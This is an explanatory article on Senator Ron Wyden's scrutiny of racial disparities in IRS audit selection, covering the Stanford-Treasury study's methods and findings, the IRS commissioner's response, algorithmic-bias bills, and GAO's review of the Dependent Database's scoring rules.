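# Ron Wyden and racial disparities in IRS audit selection

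## The study that found Black taxpayers were audited more often

Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, chaired the US Senate Finance Committee in 2023 and is poised to chair it again after the November 2026 elections, according to OPB's *Democrats will try to roll back Medicaid cuts, stop tariffs* (2026). The committee's jurisdiction includes taxation and oversight of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), according to LegBranch's *Senate Committee on Finance*. The committee also holds confirmation hearings for nominees to run the IRS.

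On 30 January 2023, a team from Stanford, other universities, the Treasury and the IRS released a working paper, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2023). By its estimate, Black taxpayers were between 2.9 and 4.7 times as likely as everyone else to face an audit. About two weeks later, at Danny Werfel's nomination hearing, Wyden said, "Members of this committee think this is very, very serious," and asked Werfel to report back on the causes and a remedy. Congress had voted the IRS roughly $80 billion the year before, and, according to Bloomberg Law's *Study on Racial Disparities in Audits Fuels Push for IRS Fix* (2023), Democratic lawmakers wanted the agency to spend some of it on this problem.

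### Audits, credits and frozen refunds

In an audit, or examination, the IRS requires a taxpayer to support the claims made on a tax return. Most audits are correspondence audits, in which an examiner writes to ask for proof of one or a few items and the taxpayer mails back documents. Field audits, in which an examiner usually visits a home or business, cover more of the return and cost far more. About 85% of the roughly 626,000 audits of individuals that the IRS closed in fiscal year 2022 were by correspondence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Distribution of IRS Audits by Income and Race* (2023).

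Many of those letters concern refundable tax credits. When a refundable credit exceeds the tax owed, the government pays the taxpayer the difference, which it doesn't do for ordinary credits. The largest such program for workers with low and moderate incomes is the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC). In 2014, about 19% of taxpayers claimed it and received $2,122 on average, though a parent of three or more children could receive up to $6,143. To count for the credit, a child must be related to the claimant in one of several ways and live with the claimant for more than half the year.

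About two-thirds of EITC audits begin before the IRS has sent the refund, and the IRS then freezes the credit until the audit ends. In 2014, a single parent of three could earn up to $46,997 and still qualify, and the frozen credit might be worth several weeks' pay or more. If the parent misses the letter or cannot find the right papers, the IRS will generally disallow the claim, even if the family was entitled to the money. The Congressional Research Service notes that people who have been through an EITC audit appear less likely to claim the credit in later years, even when the audit found nothing wrong.

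### Estimating race from names and addresses

The IRS does not ask taxpayers their race, and for a long time nobody outside the government could examine its audit records. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI traces the study to an executive order President Biden signed on his first day in office, directing federal agencies to assess how their programs affect racial equity (Stanford HAI, 2023). Treasury economists then gave a Stanford team access to anonymised tax data.

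The team had data on about 148 million returns for tax year 2014, the latest year for which nearly all audits were complete, and on about 780,000 audits of those returns. It also had data on nearly 72,000 returns from 2010 to 2014 that the IRS had picked at random for its National Research Program, in which examiners check returns almost line by line. The random audits matter because ordinary audits find errors only among people the IRS already had some reason to pick.

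The researchers estimated race from a taxpayer's first name, surname and census block group, a neighbourhood of typically 600 to 3,000 people. Data on the racial make-up of first names came from mortgage applications, of surnames from the 2010 census, and of block groups from a Census Bureau survey. The researchers used Bayes' rule to combine these into a probability that the taxpayer was Black. For example, an invented taxpayer might have a first name three times as common among Black people as among others, a surname twice as common, and a block group that is home to twice as large a share of all Black people as of all others. About 12% of the population is Black, so the odds start at 12 to 88, or 0.136. Multiplying by 3, 2 and 2 gives odds of 1.64, which is a probability of 62%.

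The multiplication assumes that the three clues are independent once race is known, which the authors call a strong assumption that is probably false in practice. Only 4.4% of taxpayers had an estimated probability of 90% or more of being Black, while 77% had one of 10% or less. Hispanic and multiracial people count as non-Black throughout.

Probabilities like these can mislead in either direction. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, report that errors in this family of methods generally shrink estimated disparities, while *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) cites mortgage studies in which regressions on imputed race overstated them. The audit study turns this to advantage by using two estimators, one that should come out too low and one that should come out too high. A small example, again with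 invented numbers, shows how they work:

| Invented data | Audits of Black taxpayers | Audits of others | All audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, each 20% likely to be Black | 5 of 200 | 8 of 800 | 13 of 1,000 |
| Group B, each 80% likely to be Black | 32 of 800 | 4 of 200 | 36 of 1,000 |
| Both groups | 37 of 1,000 | 12 of 1,000 | 49 of 2,000 |

The true gap is 2.5 percentage points (3.7% minus 1.2%). A researcher who cannot observe race has only the last column and the probabilities.

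The probabilistic estimator splits each audit according to the probability that the taxpayer is Black. An audit in group B counts as 0.8 of an audit of a Black taxpayer and 0.2 of an audit of someone else. This gives 31.4 audits per 1,000 Black taxpayers and 17.6 per 1,000 others, a gap of about 1.4 percentage points. The estimated gap is too small because the method assumes that Black taxpayers and others in the same group were audited at the same rate, when Black taxpayers in both groups were audited more often.

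The linear estimator fits a line through the two groups. The audit rate rises from 1.3% to 3.6% as the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8, so a line extended from 0 to 1 rises by about 3.8 percentage points. This time the estimate is too large. Audit rates in group B are higher for everybody, perhaps because incomes there are lower, and the estimate includes all of that difference as if it were due to race.

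In general terms, let D be the true gap, Y whether a return faces an audit, B whether the taxpayer is Black, and b the estimated probability. With accurate probabilities and a large sample,

probabilistic estimate = D − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)

linear estimate = D + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b)

If both covariances are positive, the true disparity lies between the two estimates. The first is positive when Black taxpayers are audited more often than other taxpayers with the same estimated probability of being Black. The second is positive when, among taxpayers of the same race, audits become more common as that probability rises.

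The researchers could check whether real taxpayers fit that pattern because North Carolina's voter rolls record race. Treasury staff matched about 2.5 million taxpayers, 47% of the state's filers, to those rolls. Both covariances were positive for taxpayers as a whole and for EITC claimants. For people who do not claim the EITC, the second covariance was too uncertain to tell whether it was positive, so the upper bound for that group is less reliable. Voter records from six other states gave similar results. The finding depends heavily on this check, because an older method that makes no assumption about the covariances yields bounds too wide to rule out *lower* audit rates for Black taxpayers, as Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in the revised manuscript.

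The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the working paper in detail for *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report addressed to Wyden. GAO judged the study reliable for its own purposes but had two reservations. North Carolina's voter registry used narrower racial categories for older people, whose answers may not be interchangeable with those of everyone who filed in 2014. The first-name data came from mortgage records, which over-represent homeowners, and home ownership differs by race. GAO warned that the results may not hold for all taxpayers if the method is sensitive to either issue.

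The second worry is easier to answer. The authors repeated the estimate using neighbourhood alone, which requires no names and therefore no mortgage records, and the result barely changed. They also cite a working paper by Derby, Dowd and Mortenson (2024) that confirmed the disparity among residents of certain tax-subsidised apartments. Lu, Wan and colleagues (2024) found in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates* that allowing for uncertainty in the probabilities widens the margin of error only slightly.

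### The size of the gap and where it arises

The probabilistic estimator put the audit rate at 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The linear estimator put the gap at 1.34 points. Both gaps are larger than the overall audit rate of 0.54%. Black taxpayers were audited at 2.9 times the rate of others by the first estimate and 4.7 times by the second. Results were comparable for four other tax years between 2010 and 2018.

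Almost all of the gap comes from correspondence audits, which the IRS conducts by mail. They account for 0.80 of the 0.81 percentage points in the lower estimate. The IRS picked Black and non-Black taxpayers for field and office audits at similar rates.

Black taxpayers' higher rate of claiming the EITC does not fully explain the disparity, although the IRS audited 1.45% of EITC returns and only 0.31% of other returns. The gap was wider among EITC claimants, at 1.96 to 2.90 percentage points, and Black claimants were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to be audited as non-Black claimants. Among people who did not claim the credit, the gap was 0.10 to 0.18 points. According to Stanford HAI, the working paper found that Black taxpayers made 21% of EITC claims and received 43% of EITC audits. Single men who claimed dependents had the highest audit rates, at 7.73% for Black men and 3.46% for others.

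The share of the overall disparity that comes from the audit gap among EITC claimants depends on how that gap is weighted. The weight is the share of taxpayers who claim the credit, which the probabilistic estimate puts at about 32% for Black taxpayers and 17% for others. The gap among claimants makes up 78% of the total when weighted by the Black claim rate and 41% when weighted by the rate for other taxpayers. The authors' preferred method uses both rates and gives 70% to 73%. Across all their methods, the figure ranges from 32% to 83%.

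That range probably has something to do with a change of wording. In the working paper, Elzayn and colleagues called differing audit rates among EITC claimants the "main source" of the disparity, and the figure in circulation at the time was 78%. In the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* article, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) called them "an important driver", which fits the evidence better. IRS researchers had meanwhile reached a preliminary result that also supports the weaker wording. According to the Congressional Research Service, they found that equal audit rates for EITC and non-EITC returns would narrow the gap about as much as equal rates for Black and non-Black EITC claimants.

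### What the selection system looks for

Deliberate discrimination is unlikely to be the cause of the disparity. The IRS selects most EITC returns for audit by computer, about three-quarters of them through a system called the Dependent Database, and race is not among the inputs. The researchers therefore examined whether the disparity results from what the selection system is built to find.

The researchers treated the randomly audited returns as a small population with known errors and simulated several ways of picking 1.45% of EITC claimants, the actual audit rate. Two rules ranked returns by total underreported tax, and two ranked them by overclaimed refundable credits alone. In each pair, one rule used perfect knowledge of the errors, which no tax agency could have, and the other used predictions from a machine-learning model with largely the same information as the IRS. The table gives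 the lower-bound (probabilistic) estimates.

| How returns are chosen | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Total underreported tax, known | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Total underreported tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Overclaimed credits, known | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |

Changing what the audit selection rule predicts reverses the disparity. The rule that predicts overclaimed credits comes closest to what the IRS actually did, and predicting them is also the publicly stated purpose of the Dependent Database. The match is close but circumstantial, because IRS policy kept the researchers from publishing the real formula.

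This happens because each target finds different kinds of error. Some people run a business or work as contractors, earn a good income and report so little of it that they appear to qualify for the EITC. The amount of income they can hide has no limit, while a credit can be overclaimed only up to its maximum. A rule that targets total underpaid tax therefore selects mostly business owners. Of the returns chosen with perfect knowledge, 86% had underreported business income, and the average error was $22,578. The people who hide the most business income are disproportionately non-Black.

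When returns are instead selected for overclaimed credits, the most common error is claiming a child who does not qualify. In 80% of the returns chosen with perfect knowledge, the taxpayer had wrongly claimed a dependent, and the average error was $9,595. Such mistakes appear on 26.6% of Black claimants' returns and 16.3% of others'. The authors do not try to establish why, but they point to lower marriage rates among Black Americans and to rules that generally prevent someone who lives with an unmarried partner and helps raise the partner's child from claiming that child.

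### Does a difference in compliance explain the disparity?

Differences in how often Black and non-Black claimants overclaim credits explain only part of the gap in their audit rates. If the IRS selected returns with perfect knowledge of overclaimed credits, it would still audit Black claimants more, by 1.08 percentage points, which is a little over half the actual gap of 1.96 points. Differences in total underreporting don't fully explain the gap either. Black claimants tend to underreport somewhat more, except in the very largest cases, but their audit rate was higher at every level of underreporting, from none to the top tenth.

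Prediction errors may explain some of the remaining disparity. Among claimants whom the perfect rule would not have selected, the researchers' prediction model wrongly selected 2.2% of Black claimants and 0.9% of others. The IRS's measure of whether a child has been wrongly claimed showed the same pattern. One possible cause is missing information in the birth records that the agency uses to check family relationships. The father's details were missing for 53.6% of the children on Black claimants' returns and 36.9% of those on other returns. When the researchers retrained their model without six features that were strongly associated with race, the disparity fell substantially and the model performed about as well as before. They do not claim that the IRS could achieve the same result by removing those six features.

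The 2023 working paper listed the pursuit of a low no-change rate (the share of audits that leave the return as filed) among the policies that raise audit rates for Black taxpayers. By that reasoning, a system designed to find errors of any size would select more Black claimants than one designed to find large sums. The revised analysis found that this depends on the target. When the target is overclaimed credits, as at the IRS, a model built to find any overclaim above $100 produced a smaller disparity than one built to find the most dollars.

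Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370 on average, compared with about $23 for other EITC returns. If the IRS kept the same audit rate but selected returns based on total tax instead of credits, the share of EITC audits involving substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93%, and the cost of EITC audits would increase almost tenfold. Elzayn and colleagues calculate that the extra tax detected would far exceed the extra cost, but they accept that the IRS would probably have to audit fewer EITC returns in the short run.

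Thomas Hertz, an IRS economist and co-author of the study, said at a conference in June 2023 that the revenue estimates hold only if every audit is a full research audit of about 18 hours. A typical EITC audit by mail takes about an hour and a half, he said. He concluded that the approach was "not a feasible trajectory" if the IRS simply copied it into its operations, Shaw reported in *How the Tax World Has Responded to Stanford's Study*. His objection was to the remedy, not to the study's measurement of the disparity. The IRS has since said it will study checking business deductions by mail, which might be a cheaper version of the approach.

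## What Wyden asked and what the IRS acknowledged

### The 60-day request

Wyden raised the study's findings with Danny Werfel at Werfel's nomination hearing on 15 February 2023. Werfel had been a federal budget official under Presidents George W. Bush and Obama, had run the IRS as acting commissioner for eight months in 2013, and had worked as a consultant since. The hearing transcript appears in the Senate Finance Committee's *Nomination of Daniel I. Werfel* (2024).

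Wyden first said that low-income taxpayers who claimed the EITC were over eight times more likely to be audited than large partnerships, which billionaires favour. Werfel agreed that the IRS's audits looked unbalanced. Wyden then asked what Werfel would do to find the reasons for the racial disparity and correct it. Werfel said a disparate impact on racial minorities would be "particularly alarming", but that from outside the agency he did not yet have a good sense of the issue.

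Wyden pressed Werfel to commit to giving the committee, within 60 days of his confirmation, "the underlying reasons, in your view" and a plan to correct the problem. Werfel said that as soon as he arrived he would talk to the staff working on it and "report back to you on what we're finding." Wyden repeated, "Sixty days," and Werfel answered, "Understood, Senator."

Werfel had therefore agreed to report on work in progress. He did not say that he would know the causes or have a remedy within 60 days, and "understood" is slightly weaker than the "yes" he gave to several other requests that morning. His listeners still treated it as a firm commitment. Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat, said later in the hearing that Werfel had committed to report back in 60 days, and that the disparity also greatly concerned Tim Scott, a Republican member of the committee. In April Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote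 to Werfel and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen, welcoming the commitment. She also urged the IRS to collect data on race, with safeguards, and to look for racial inequities in refund delays, penalties and asset seizures as well as in audits.

### The letter of 15 May 2023

Werfel replied to Wyden on 15 May, about two months after the Senate confirmed him. He wrote that the IRS's initial findings "support the conclusion" that the agency "may" be auditing Black taxpayers more often than their share of the population would suggest.

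This is a much smaller claim than the one Elzayn and colleagues made. If 12% of taxpayers are Black, the study's ratios imply that between 28% and 39% of audits fall on Black taxpayers. Werfel's sentence would be true even if the figure were only 13%. By comparing audits with population share, he also left room for the simple explanation that Black taxpayers claim the EITC more often and the IRS audits EITC returns more often. The researchers' more troubling finding was that a large gap remains among EITC claimants.

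In the letter, Werfel attributed the bigger numbers to the study without endorsing or disputing them. He wrote that "a recent study estimated, using imputed race values," that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at three to five times the rate of others, and that the research "suggests" most of the disparity comes from correspondence audits of EITC claimants. He said the agency was "deeply concerned by these findings" and that any estimate of audit rates by race carries "substantial uncertainty".

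Some of that caution disappeared in the news coverage. NPR's Jonathan Franklin, in WRVO's *IRS chief says agency is 'deeply concerned' by higher audit rates*, began by reporting that an internal IRS investigation "has confirmed" the higher rates. He also wrote that the agency was deeply concerned by the findings of its own investigation, though Werfel had used those words about the published study. Daniel Ho of Stanford, one of the researchers, told NPR that the letter affirmed what the team had found, and gave the three-to-five ratio in the same sentence. Werfel had confirmed only the direction of the gap, qualified with "may", and had given no IRS figure, but a listener could easily have concluded that the IRS had reproduced the ratio.

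Werfel did not give Wyden the causes of the disparity or a finished remedy. He wrote that IRS researchers needed more time and were evaluating how much the agency's audit priorities, automated processes and available data contributed to it. He was more specific about one possible change to case selection, "optimizing on broader tax issues rather than focusing on EITC overclaims". The published study of the disparity had included a simulation of much the same change. Werfel's phrasing also implies that the IRS was selecting for EITC overclaims, for which the study had offered only circumstantial evidence.

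He added in a footnote that the IRS had used the study's race probabilities to review past audit outcomes and would not use them to choose individual taxpayers for audit.

Werfel made a number of undertakings, some much firmer than others.

| Subject | What Werfel undertook | When |
|---|---|---|
| Audit selection | To "identify and implement changes" | Before the next filing season, which would open in early 2024 |
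| EITC selection algorithms | To keep evaluating them, as the "topmost priority" in a wider research effort on fairness | No date |
| Publication | To share research findings and corrective actions outside the agency | As the work progressed |
| Other groups | To look for disparities by age, gender, geography, race and ethnicity | No date |
| Help for claimants | To teach underserved communities about credits and the documents they require | No date |
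| Tax preparers | To speed up research on people who prepare returns for pay without identifying themselves | No date |
| Updates to Congress | He "expect[ed] to be able to" update Wyden and the committee | Regularly |

Werfel set a deadline only for the commitment on audit selection, and he set no measure of success for any of his commitments. He did not say how far the disparity should fall or how the IRS would measure it from year to year. Strictly speaking, he could keep the most important commitment by making almost any change to the selection system before the filing season, regardless of its effect on the disparity.

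The item on tax preparers is more about errors on returns than about how the IRS selects returns for audit. Werfel wrote, without citing figures, that initial evidence "confirms" that dishonest preparers, including the unidentified "ghost preparers", do a disproportionate share of their business in minority communities. If he was right, paid preparers may be responsible for some of the children wrongly claimed on Black taxpayers' returns. He pointed to a Treasury proposal for higher penalties, which needed Congress to act. At the hearing, Brown had asked him about minimum competency standards for paid preparers, which also needed legislation, and Werfel had agreed that they would reduce errors in EITC claims.

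### Wyden's diagnosis: biased algorithms

Wyden issued a statement the same day. The publisher Tax Analysts printed it with the letter as Werfel and Wyden's *Werfel, Wyden Discuss Fixing Racial Disparities in Audit Rates* (2023). He called the disparity "a shameful consequence of two main issues": racial discrimination reproduced by algorithms, and Republican cuts to the IRS budget.

Wyden said discrimination "routinely shows up in algorithms" used by public agencies and companies, even when their makers intend them to be race-neutral. He is right that a selection system can produce racial disparities even if it doesn't use race, and the audit study is strong evidence for this.

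Wyden also called the algorithms "flawed", but much of the disparity comes from officials' decision about which errors to pursue. In the researchers' simulations, over half of the gap among EITC claimants remained even with perfect knowledge of who had overclaimed, and the disparity reversed when the researchers changed the algorithm's target. A more accurate algorithm would carry out the officials' decision more faithfully, so it would not necessarily audit Black and non-Black taxpayers at similar rates.

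Wyden's explanation fits the rest of the gap better. Some of it may come from prediction errors, which could reflect incomplete birth records the IRS relies on. Someone could reasonably trace those incomplete records, or the differences in marriage rates that make some claims incorrect, to a longer history of discrimination. The researchers did not try to answer that question, which audit data cannot settle.

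Wyden said he would make sure that the agency "retools these algorithms to eliminate any racial bias". Fixing prediction errors would reduce the racial disparity but leave a good part of it. Selecting audits by total underreported tax instead would probably reverse it. Wyden did not say whether he would count that as eliminating bias.

### Wyden's diagnosis: budget cuts

Wyden had made most of his case about money three months earlier, in his *Wyden Hearing Statement on Werfel IRS Nomination* (2023). He said audit rates for people making more than $5 million a year had fallen by 90% over a decade, while the rate for working people "didn't budge". Between 2012 and 2020, the unreported tax the IRS uncovered in corporate audits fell by nearly 60%. In the May statement he connected this to race, arguing that budget cuts drove out the trained staff who could catch wealthy tax cheats and left the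 agency over-reliant on algorithms that pick out Black Americans.

The study's cost figures make this plausible. Auditing an ordinary EITC return costs $23, while auditing one with substantial business income costs $370, so an agency that is losing staff has an obvious reason to prefer the cheaper audits. The cuts could therefore also contribute to the racial gap among EITC claimants, because the cheaper audits mostly miss the people who hide the most business income, who are disproportionately non-Black.

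Still, the cuts probably cannot explain as much as Wyden wanted them to. If the cuts had caused the gap, it should have widened as the budget shrank, yet Elzayn and colleagues found comparable results for four other tax years between 2010 and 2018. This is a rough check, because they did not set out to study budgets. More money alone would not close the gap either, because a well-funded IRS that kept ranking EITC returns by overclaimed credits would keep choosing similar people.

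Much of the hearing was about Yellen's earlier directive that the IRS not use its new funding to raise audit rates for households making under $400,000. Nearly everyone who claims the EITC makes far less than that, so the directive would keep their audit rates from rising but would not change the difference between Black and non-Black claimants.

### The Republican view of IRS funding

Republicans on the committee argued mainly about the roughly $80 billion in new IRS funding. Mike Crapo of Idaho, the senior Republican, said it was more than six and a half times the agency's usual annual budget. He said Congress had already given the IRS hundreds of billions of dollars over two decades "with little improvement to show for it", and that funding had "become a scapegoat for mismanagement." He objected that nearly 60% of the new money would go to enforcement, more than 14 times the amount for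 taxpayer services. John Thune of South Dakota wanted the agency to put taxpayer services first, and John Barrasso of Wyoming called the plan a "shakedown" of small businesses and middle-class families.

They also argued about where the unpaid tax is. Ron Johnson of Wisconsin cited an estimate by the Joint Committee on Taxation, Congress's nonpartisan tax staff, that taxpayers making under $200,000 account for 78% to 90% of the shortfall from misreported income. If that is right, any serious IRS effort to close the gap will lead to audits of people of modest means, whatever Democrats intend. Wyden and Werfel thought the more important problem was complex, high-income returns that the agency lacked the skill to examine. Crapo complained that no Democrat had voted for his amendment to write the $400,000 protection into law. Wyden replied that Democrats had an "ironclad commitment" to people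 below that line and that the Republican approach would have let billionaires off. He had already said in his opening statement that Republicans struck stronger protections from the bill.

Crapo's complaint about mismanagement fits the study at least as well as Wyden's complaint about budgets, since what a selection system looks for is largely a management decision. None of this disproves Wyden's account of what the earlier cuts did.

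John Cornyn of Texas did not mention race, but he raised a point that bears more directly on the racial disparity. He cited a finding by the Treasury's tax inspector general that 28% of EITC payments in fiscal year 2021 were improper, and asked Werfel to reduce such figures "dramatically". Werfel agreed at once and said that people in Washington had known him for years as "the improper payments guy". Cornyn's request is in tension with Wyden's, because an agency that must cut improper credit payments has a strong reason to target overclaimed credits when it selects returns, and that focus appears to cause much of the disparity.

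Wyden's opening claim that working people and the middle class have a 99% rate of compliance seems to conflict with Cornyn's 28%, probably because the two senators were describing different things. Employers report wages directly to the IRS, so workers have little chance to misstate them, but employers don't report whether a child lived with a claimant for more than half the year.

### The Algorithmic Accountability Act

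In his May statement, Wyden promised to reintroduce his Algorithmic Accountability Act "in the coming weeks" to require audits of private-sector algorithms for racial bias. He said only that he was "interested in requiring similar protections against bias in government systems," which was slightly odd given that the problem was at the IRS.

Wyden first introduced the bill in 2019, and it had never got past a committee in either chamber when he brought it back in 2022, according to Engadget's *Democratic lawmakers take another stab at AI bias legislation*. He reintroduced it on 21 September 2023 with Senator Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke. That version would also have created a public register of these systems at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, and given the FTC 75 more staff, according to the Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Booker and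 Clarke Introduce Bill to Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). BSA (2023), a software industry group, supported assessments of high-risk AI but doubted that the bill was workable. The bill was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee and went no further before that Congress ended, according to LegiList's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* (2023).

Wyden tried again in June 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) would require companies to assess the effects of automated systems used for "critical decisions" about matters such as jobs, housing, credit, health care and education. Companies would do this before and after putting a system into use, report to the FTC every year, consult affected groups where possible, and try to eliminate or reduce any serious harm that a system was likely to cause.

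The duties would apply to companies with more than $50 million in average annual receipts or $250 million in equity value, and to those that use data about more than a million people, households or devices for automated decisions. Smaller firms that supply these companies with automated decision systems would be covered starting at $5 million in receipts or $25 million in equity. The FTC would have two years to write the rules, which would take effect two years later, so the duties might not bind companies until four years after the bill became law.

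The Algorithmic Accountability Act would not apply to the IRS, because it covers only persons, partnerships and corporations under the FTC's jurisdiction, not federal agencies. If Congress had passed it in 2019, it would not have required anyone to examine how the IRS selects returns. In early September 2026, LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) still showed no action on the Senate bill since it was referred to committee on the day Wyden introduced it. A related House bill was also in committee. Both bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

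Wyden also co-sponsored a different bill that is aimed at government, the U.S. Senate's *Eliminating Bias in Algorithmic Systems Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Ed Markey introduced in January 2026. He had joined Markey in an earlier version, according to the Lawyers' Committee's *Lawyers Committee Endorses the Eliminating Bias in Algorithmic Systems Act* (2023). The legislation would require every federal agency that uses, funds or oversees algorithms to have a civil rights office that focuses on bias and other harms and has experts and technologists on its staff, according to FedScoop's *Lawmakers call for civil rights offices at agencies to combat discrimination*.

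Markey's bill would probably apply to the IRS. The U.S. Senate draft, the *Eliminating Bias in Algorithmic Systems Act of 2025*, takes its definition of "agency" from an existing federal law that covers executive departments, and the IRS is part of the Treasury. A civil rights office could investigate audit selection and report on it, but the IRS would still need a way to estimate race to measure the disparity. The bill has not advanced either. LegiScan's *Eliminating Bias in Algorithmic Systems Act of 2026* (2026) listed it in September 2026 as pending before the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, with no action since January.

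## What inspectors found inside the selection system

Elzayn and colleagues had to infer the IRS's selection criteria from the returns it chose, but GAO's investigators read the program's specifications and interviewed the officials who oversee it. Wyden had asked for GAO's April 2024 report, which covered the IRS's safeguards against selecting people for audit because of demographic characteristics. GAO does not give the date of his request, but its work began in June 2022, so he probably asked at least seven months before the study by Elzayn and colleagues appeared.

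### From the workplan to the audit

GAO focused on the Wage and Investment Division, the part of the IRS that audits refundable credits. The division works entirely by mail and conducted 326,850 audits in fiscal year 2022. The Dependent Database selected 264,577 of them, or 81%, according to GAO's data. Staff picked only 4,260 returns by hand.

Selection began with a workplan, which set how many returns of each type the division would audit each month. A planning tool used the results of past audits to predict how different plans would turn out. Within the limits of staff time, staff could set the tool to favour the most money recovered or protected, the lowest share of audits ending in no change, the shortest audits or the most replies from taxpayers. In recent years they had set it to favour the most money recovered or protected.

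Officials told GAO that the plans changed little whichever goal they favoured. GAO took this as a sign that the IRS might be able to add demographic equity to the goals without losing revenue. That may be right, but adding equity might also do little to change the plans, since favouring other goals did not change them much.

The Dependent Database then applied a set of rules to returns as they arrived. Some rules checked for duplicate taxpayer numbers or examined filing status, income and the size of the credits. Others compared the children on a return with two outside sources. The Federal Case Registry, from the Department of Health and Human Services, records child-support orders and custody. Kidlink, from the Social Security Administration, links newborn children's Social Security numbers to those of their parents. If either source contradicted the return, the system flagged it automatically.

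The IRS ranked the flagged returns with a separate scoring model, which it introduced in 2009 and replaced in 2024. The model had 44 rules, drawn from patterns in past audits, that predicted the IRS would change the return. Each rule had a confidence value, and the model combined the values of the rules a return triggered into a risk score. The IRS audited the highest-scoring returns first and worked down the list until it filled its quota.

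Thomas Hertz and three IRS colleagues presented follow-up work to the audit study in June 2023. *Differences in Audit Rates by Race* (Hertz, Sartain and colleagues, 2023) states that the refundable-credit program had historically pursued incorrect credit claims rather than total understated tax, and that its models were designed mainly to avoid selecting compliant taxpayers, with revenue a secondary goal. These findings considerably strengthen the original study's explanation of the disparity.

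### Old scores and an odd formula

Some of the risk scores in the Dependent Database differed for men and women, and the IRS had not updated them since the system began in 2001. GAO does not report which sex scored higher. Higher scores for men would fit the audit study's finding that single men with dependents had the highest audit rates. They would not by themselves explain why the IRS audited Black men in that group at more than twice the rate of the other men in it, since a score that depends on sex treats Black men and other men alike.

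When GAO asked for evidence that the database's rules were valid, the IRS produced a 2001 assessment that did not explain why the agency had chosen them. Officials said that most of the rules tested basic eligibility conditions and that the IRS regularly checked how well they performed. That is a reasonable defence of a rule that detects when two people claim the same child, but a weak one for a risk score that treats men and women differently based on evidence more than twenty years old.

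GAO also found a flaw in how the model calculated scores. The final score depended on both the sum of the confidence values and the number of rules triggered. Under certain conditions, a return that triggered all the same rules as another return, plus additional ones, could receive a lower score.

GAO does not publish the formula, but a simple average could rank a return with more warning signs below one with fewer. Suppose one return triggers a single rule with a confidence value of 0.9, so its score is 0.9. Another triggers the same rule and a second one with a value of 0.6, so its score is 0.75. If the quota runs out between the two, the IRS audits only the return with fewer warning signs. GAO offers no evidence that this happened more often to one racial group than another, so it could have widened the disparity, narrowed it or left it unchanged.

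In 2021 the IRS's watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), recommended that the agency evaluate and revise its process for scoring returns, according to Tax Notes. TIGTA also found that audit rates for EITC claims looked disproportionate in certain Southern states but matched the pattern of returns the agency's filters had flagged. The filters themselves might still be at fault. IRS officials told GAO that audit rates varied by region even among the EITC returns flagged as the highest risk, and GAO could not establish why.

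The age of the scores complicates Wyden's argument about budget cuts, because the IRS was already neglecting them before the cuts began. By 2010, the scores that varied by sex had gone nine years without an update. Enforcement spending then fell by 26% after inflation between fiscal years 2010 and 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service. Those cuts may well have delayed a replacement, and Hertz and his colleagues said that improvements to the algorithms were "critically dependent" on the new IRS funding.

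### Incomplete family records

Both databases the IRS used to check children had serious gaps. Kidlink covers only parents and their children, so it cannot directly confirm that a child belongs with another relative entitled to claim the credit, such as a grandmother. It generally covers only children born after 1998, which GAO said could have affected the quality of audit selection before 2015. The audit study's main data came from tax year 2014, when the oldest qualifying children would have been missing. Some parents' Social Security numbers are also missing, and the study found that fathers' details were absent more often for children on Black claimants' returns.

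The Federal Case Registry may have information on a child whose parents have a divorce decree or who receives public assistance. Taxpayers have to submit any changes, so the registry may still show a child living with one parent after the child has moved in with the other. The IRS does not check the registry's data with the state agencies that supply it.

In 2011 the IRS found the registry too unreliable to justify denying credits without an ordinary audit, and also found geographic inconsistencies in the data. The agency kept using the registry to choose returns for audit before paying refunds because it still considered it a strong indicator of risk. Auditing taxpayers on weak evidence is reasonable if they have a real chance to answer, but for a family that misses the audit letter, the result is much the same as an automatic denial.

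The IRS has incomplete information about where children live and how they are related to the claimant, so it has to infer both. Hertz and other IRS researchers found that the resulting errors "appear to raise the audit risk" for Black EITC claimants relative to others. This agrees with the pattern of prediction errors in the audit study.

### What IRS researchers found about the causes

The June 2023 presentation used "algorithmic bias" narrowly to mean a racial difference in audit rates that remains after accounting for differences in noncompliance, taking the IRS's enforcement goals as given. For example, if Black claimants overclaimed credits 1.5 times as often as others and the IRS wanted to catch overclaims, an audit rate 1.5 times as high would not count as bias, but a rate three times as high would.

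The researchers found evidence of bias by this test. The ratio of Black to non-Black claimants' audit rates was higher than the ratio of their noncompliance rates under every definition of noncompliance the researchers used. This evidence from inside the IRS supports Wyden's complaint about biased algorithms, but it does not extend to the part of the disparity that comes from the decision to pursue credits.

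The researchers identified two sources of bias besides the errors about children: the ageing scoring model and poor scheduling. To meet weekly targets for the number of audits, the IRS went too far down the ranked list in some weeks, which lowered the quality of the audits and appears to have raised the racial disparity. Better scheduling had largely solved this by the time Hertz spoke. The researchers did not estimate how much of the disparity came from each of the three sources. "There is no magic bullet that we know of," Hertz said, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Research finds algorithms, unscrupulous preparers behind audit bias*.

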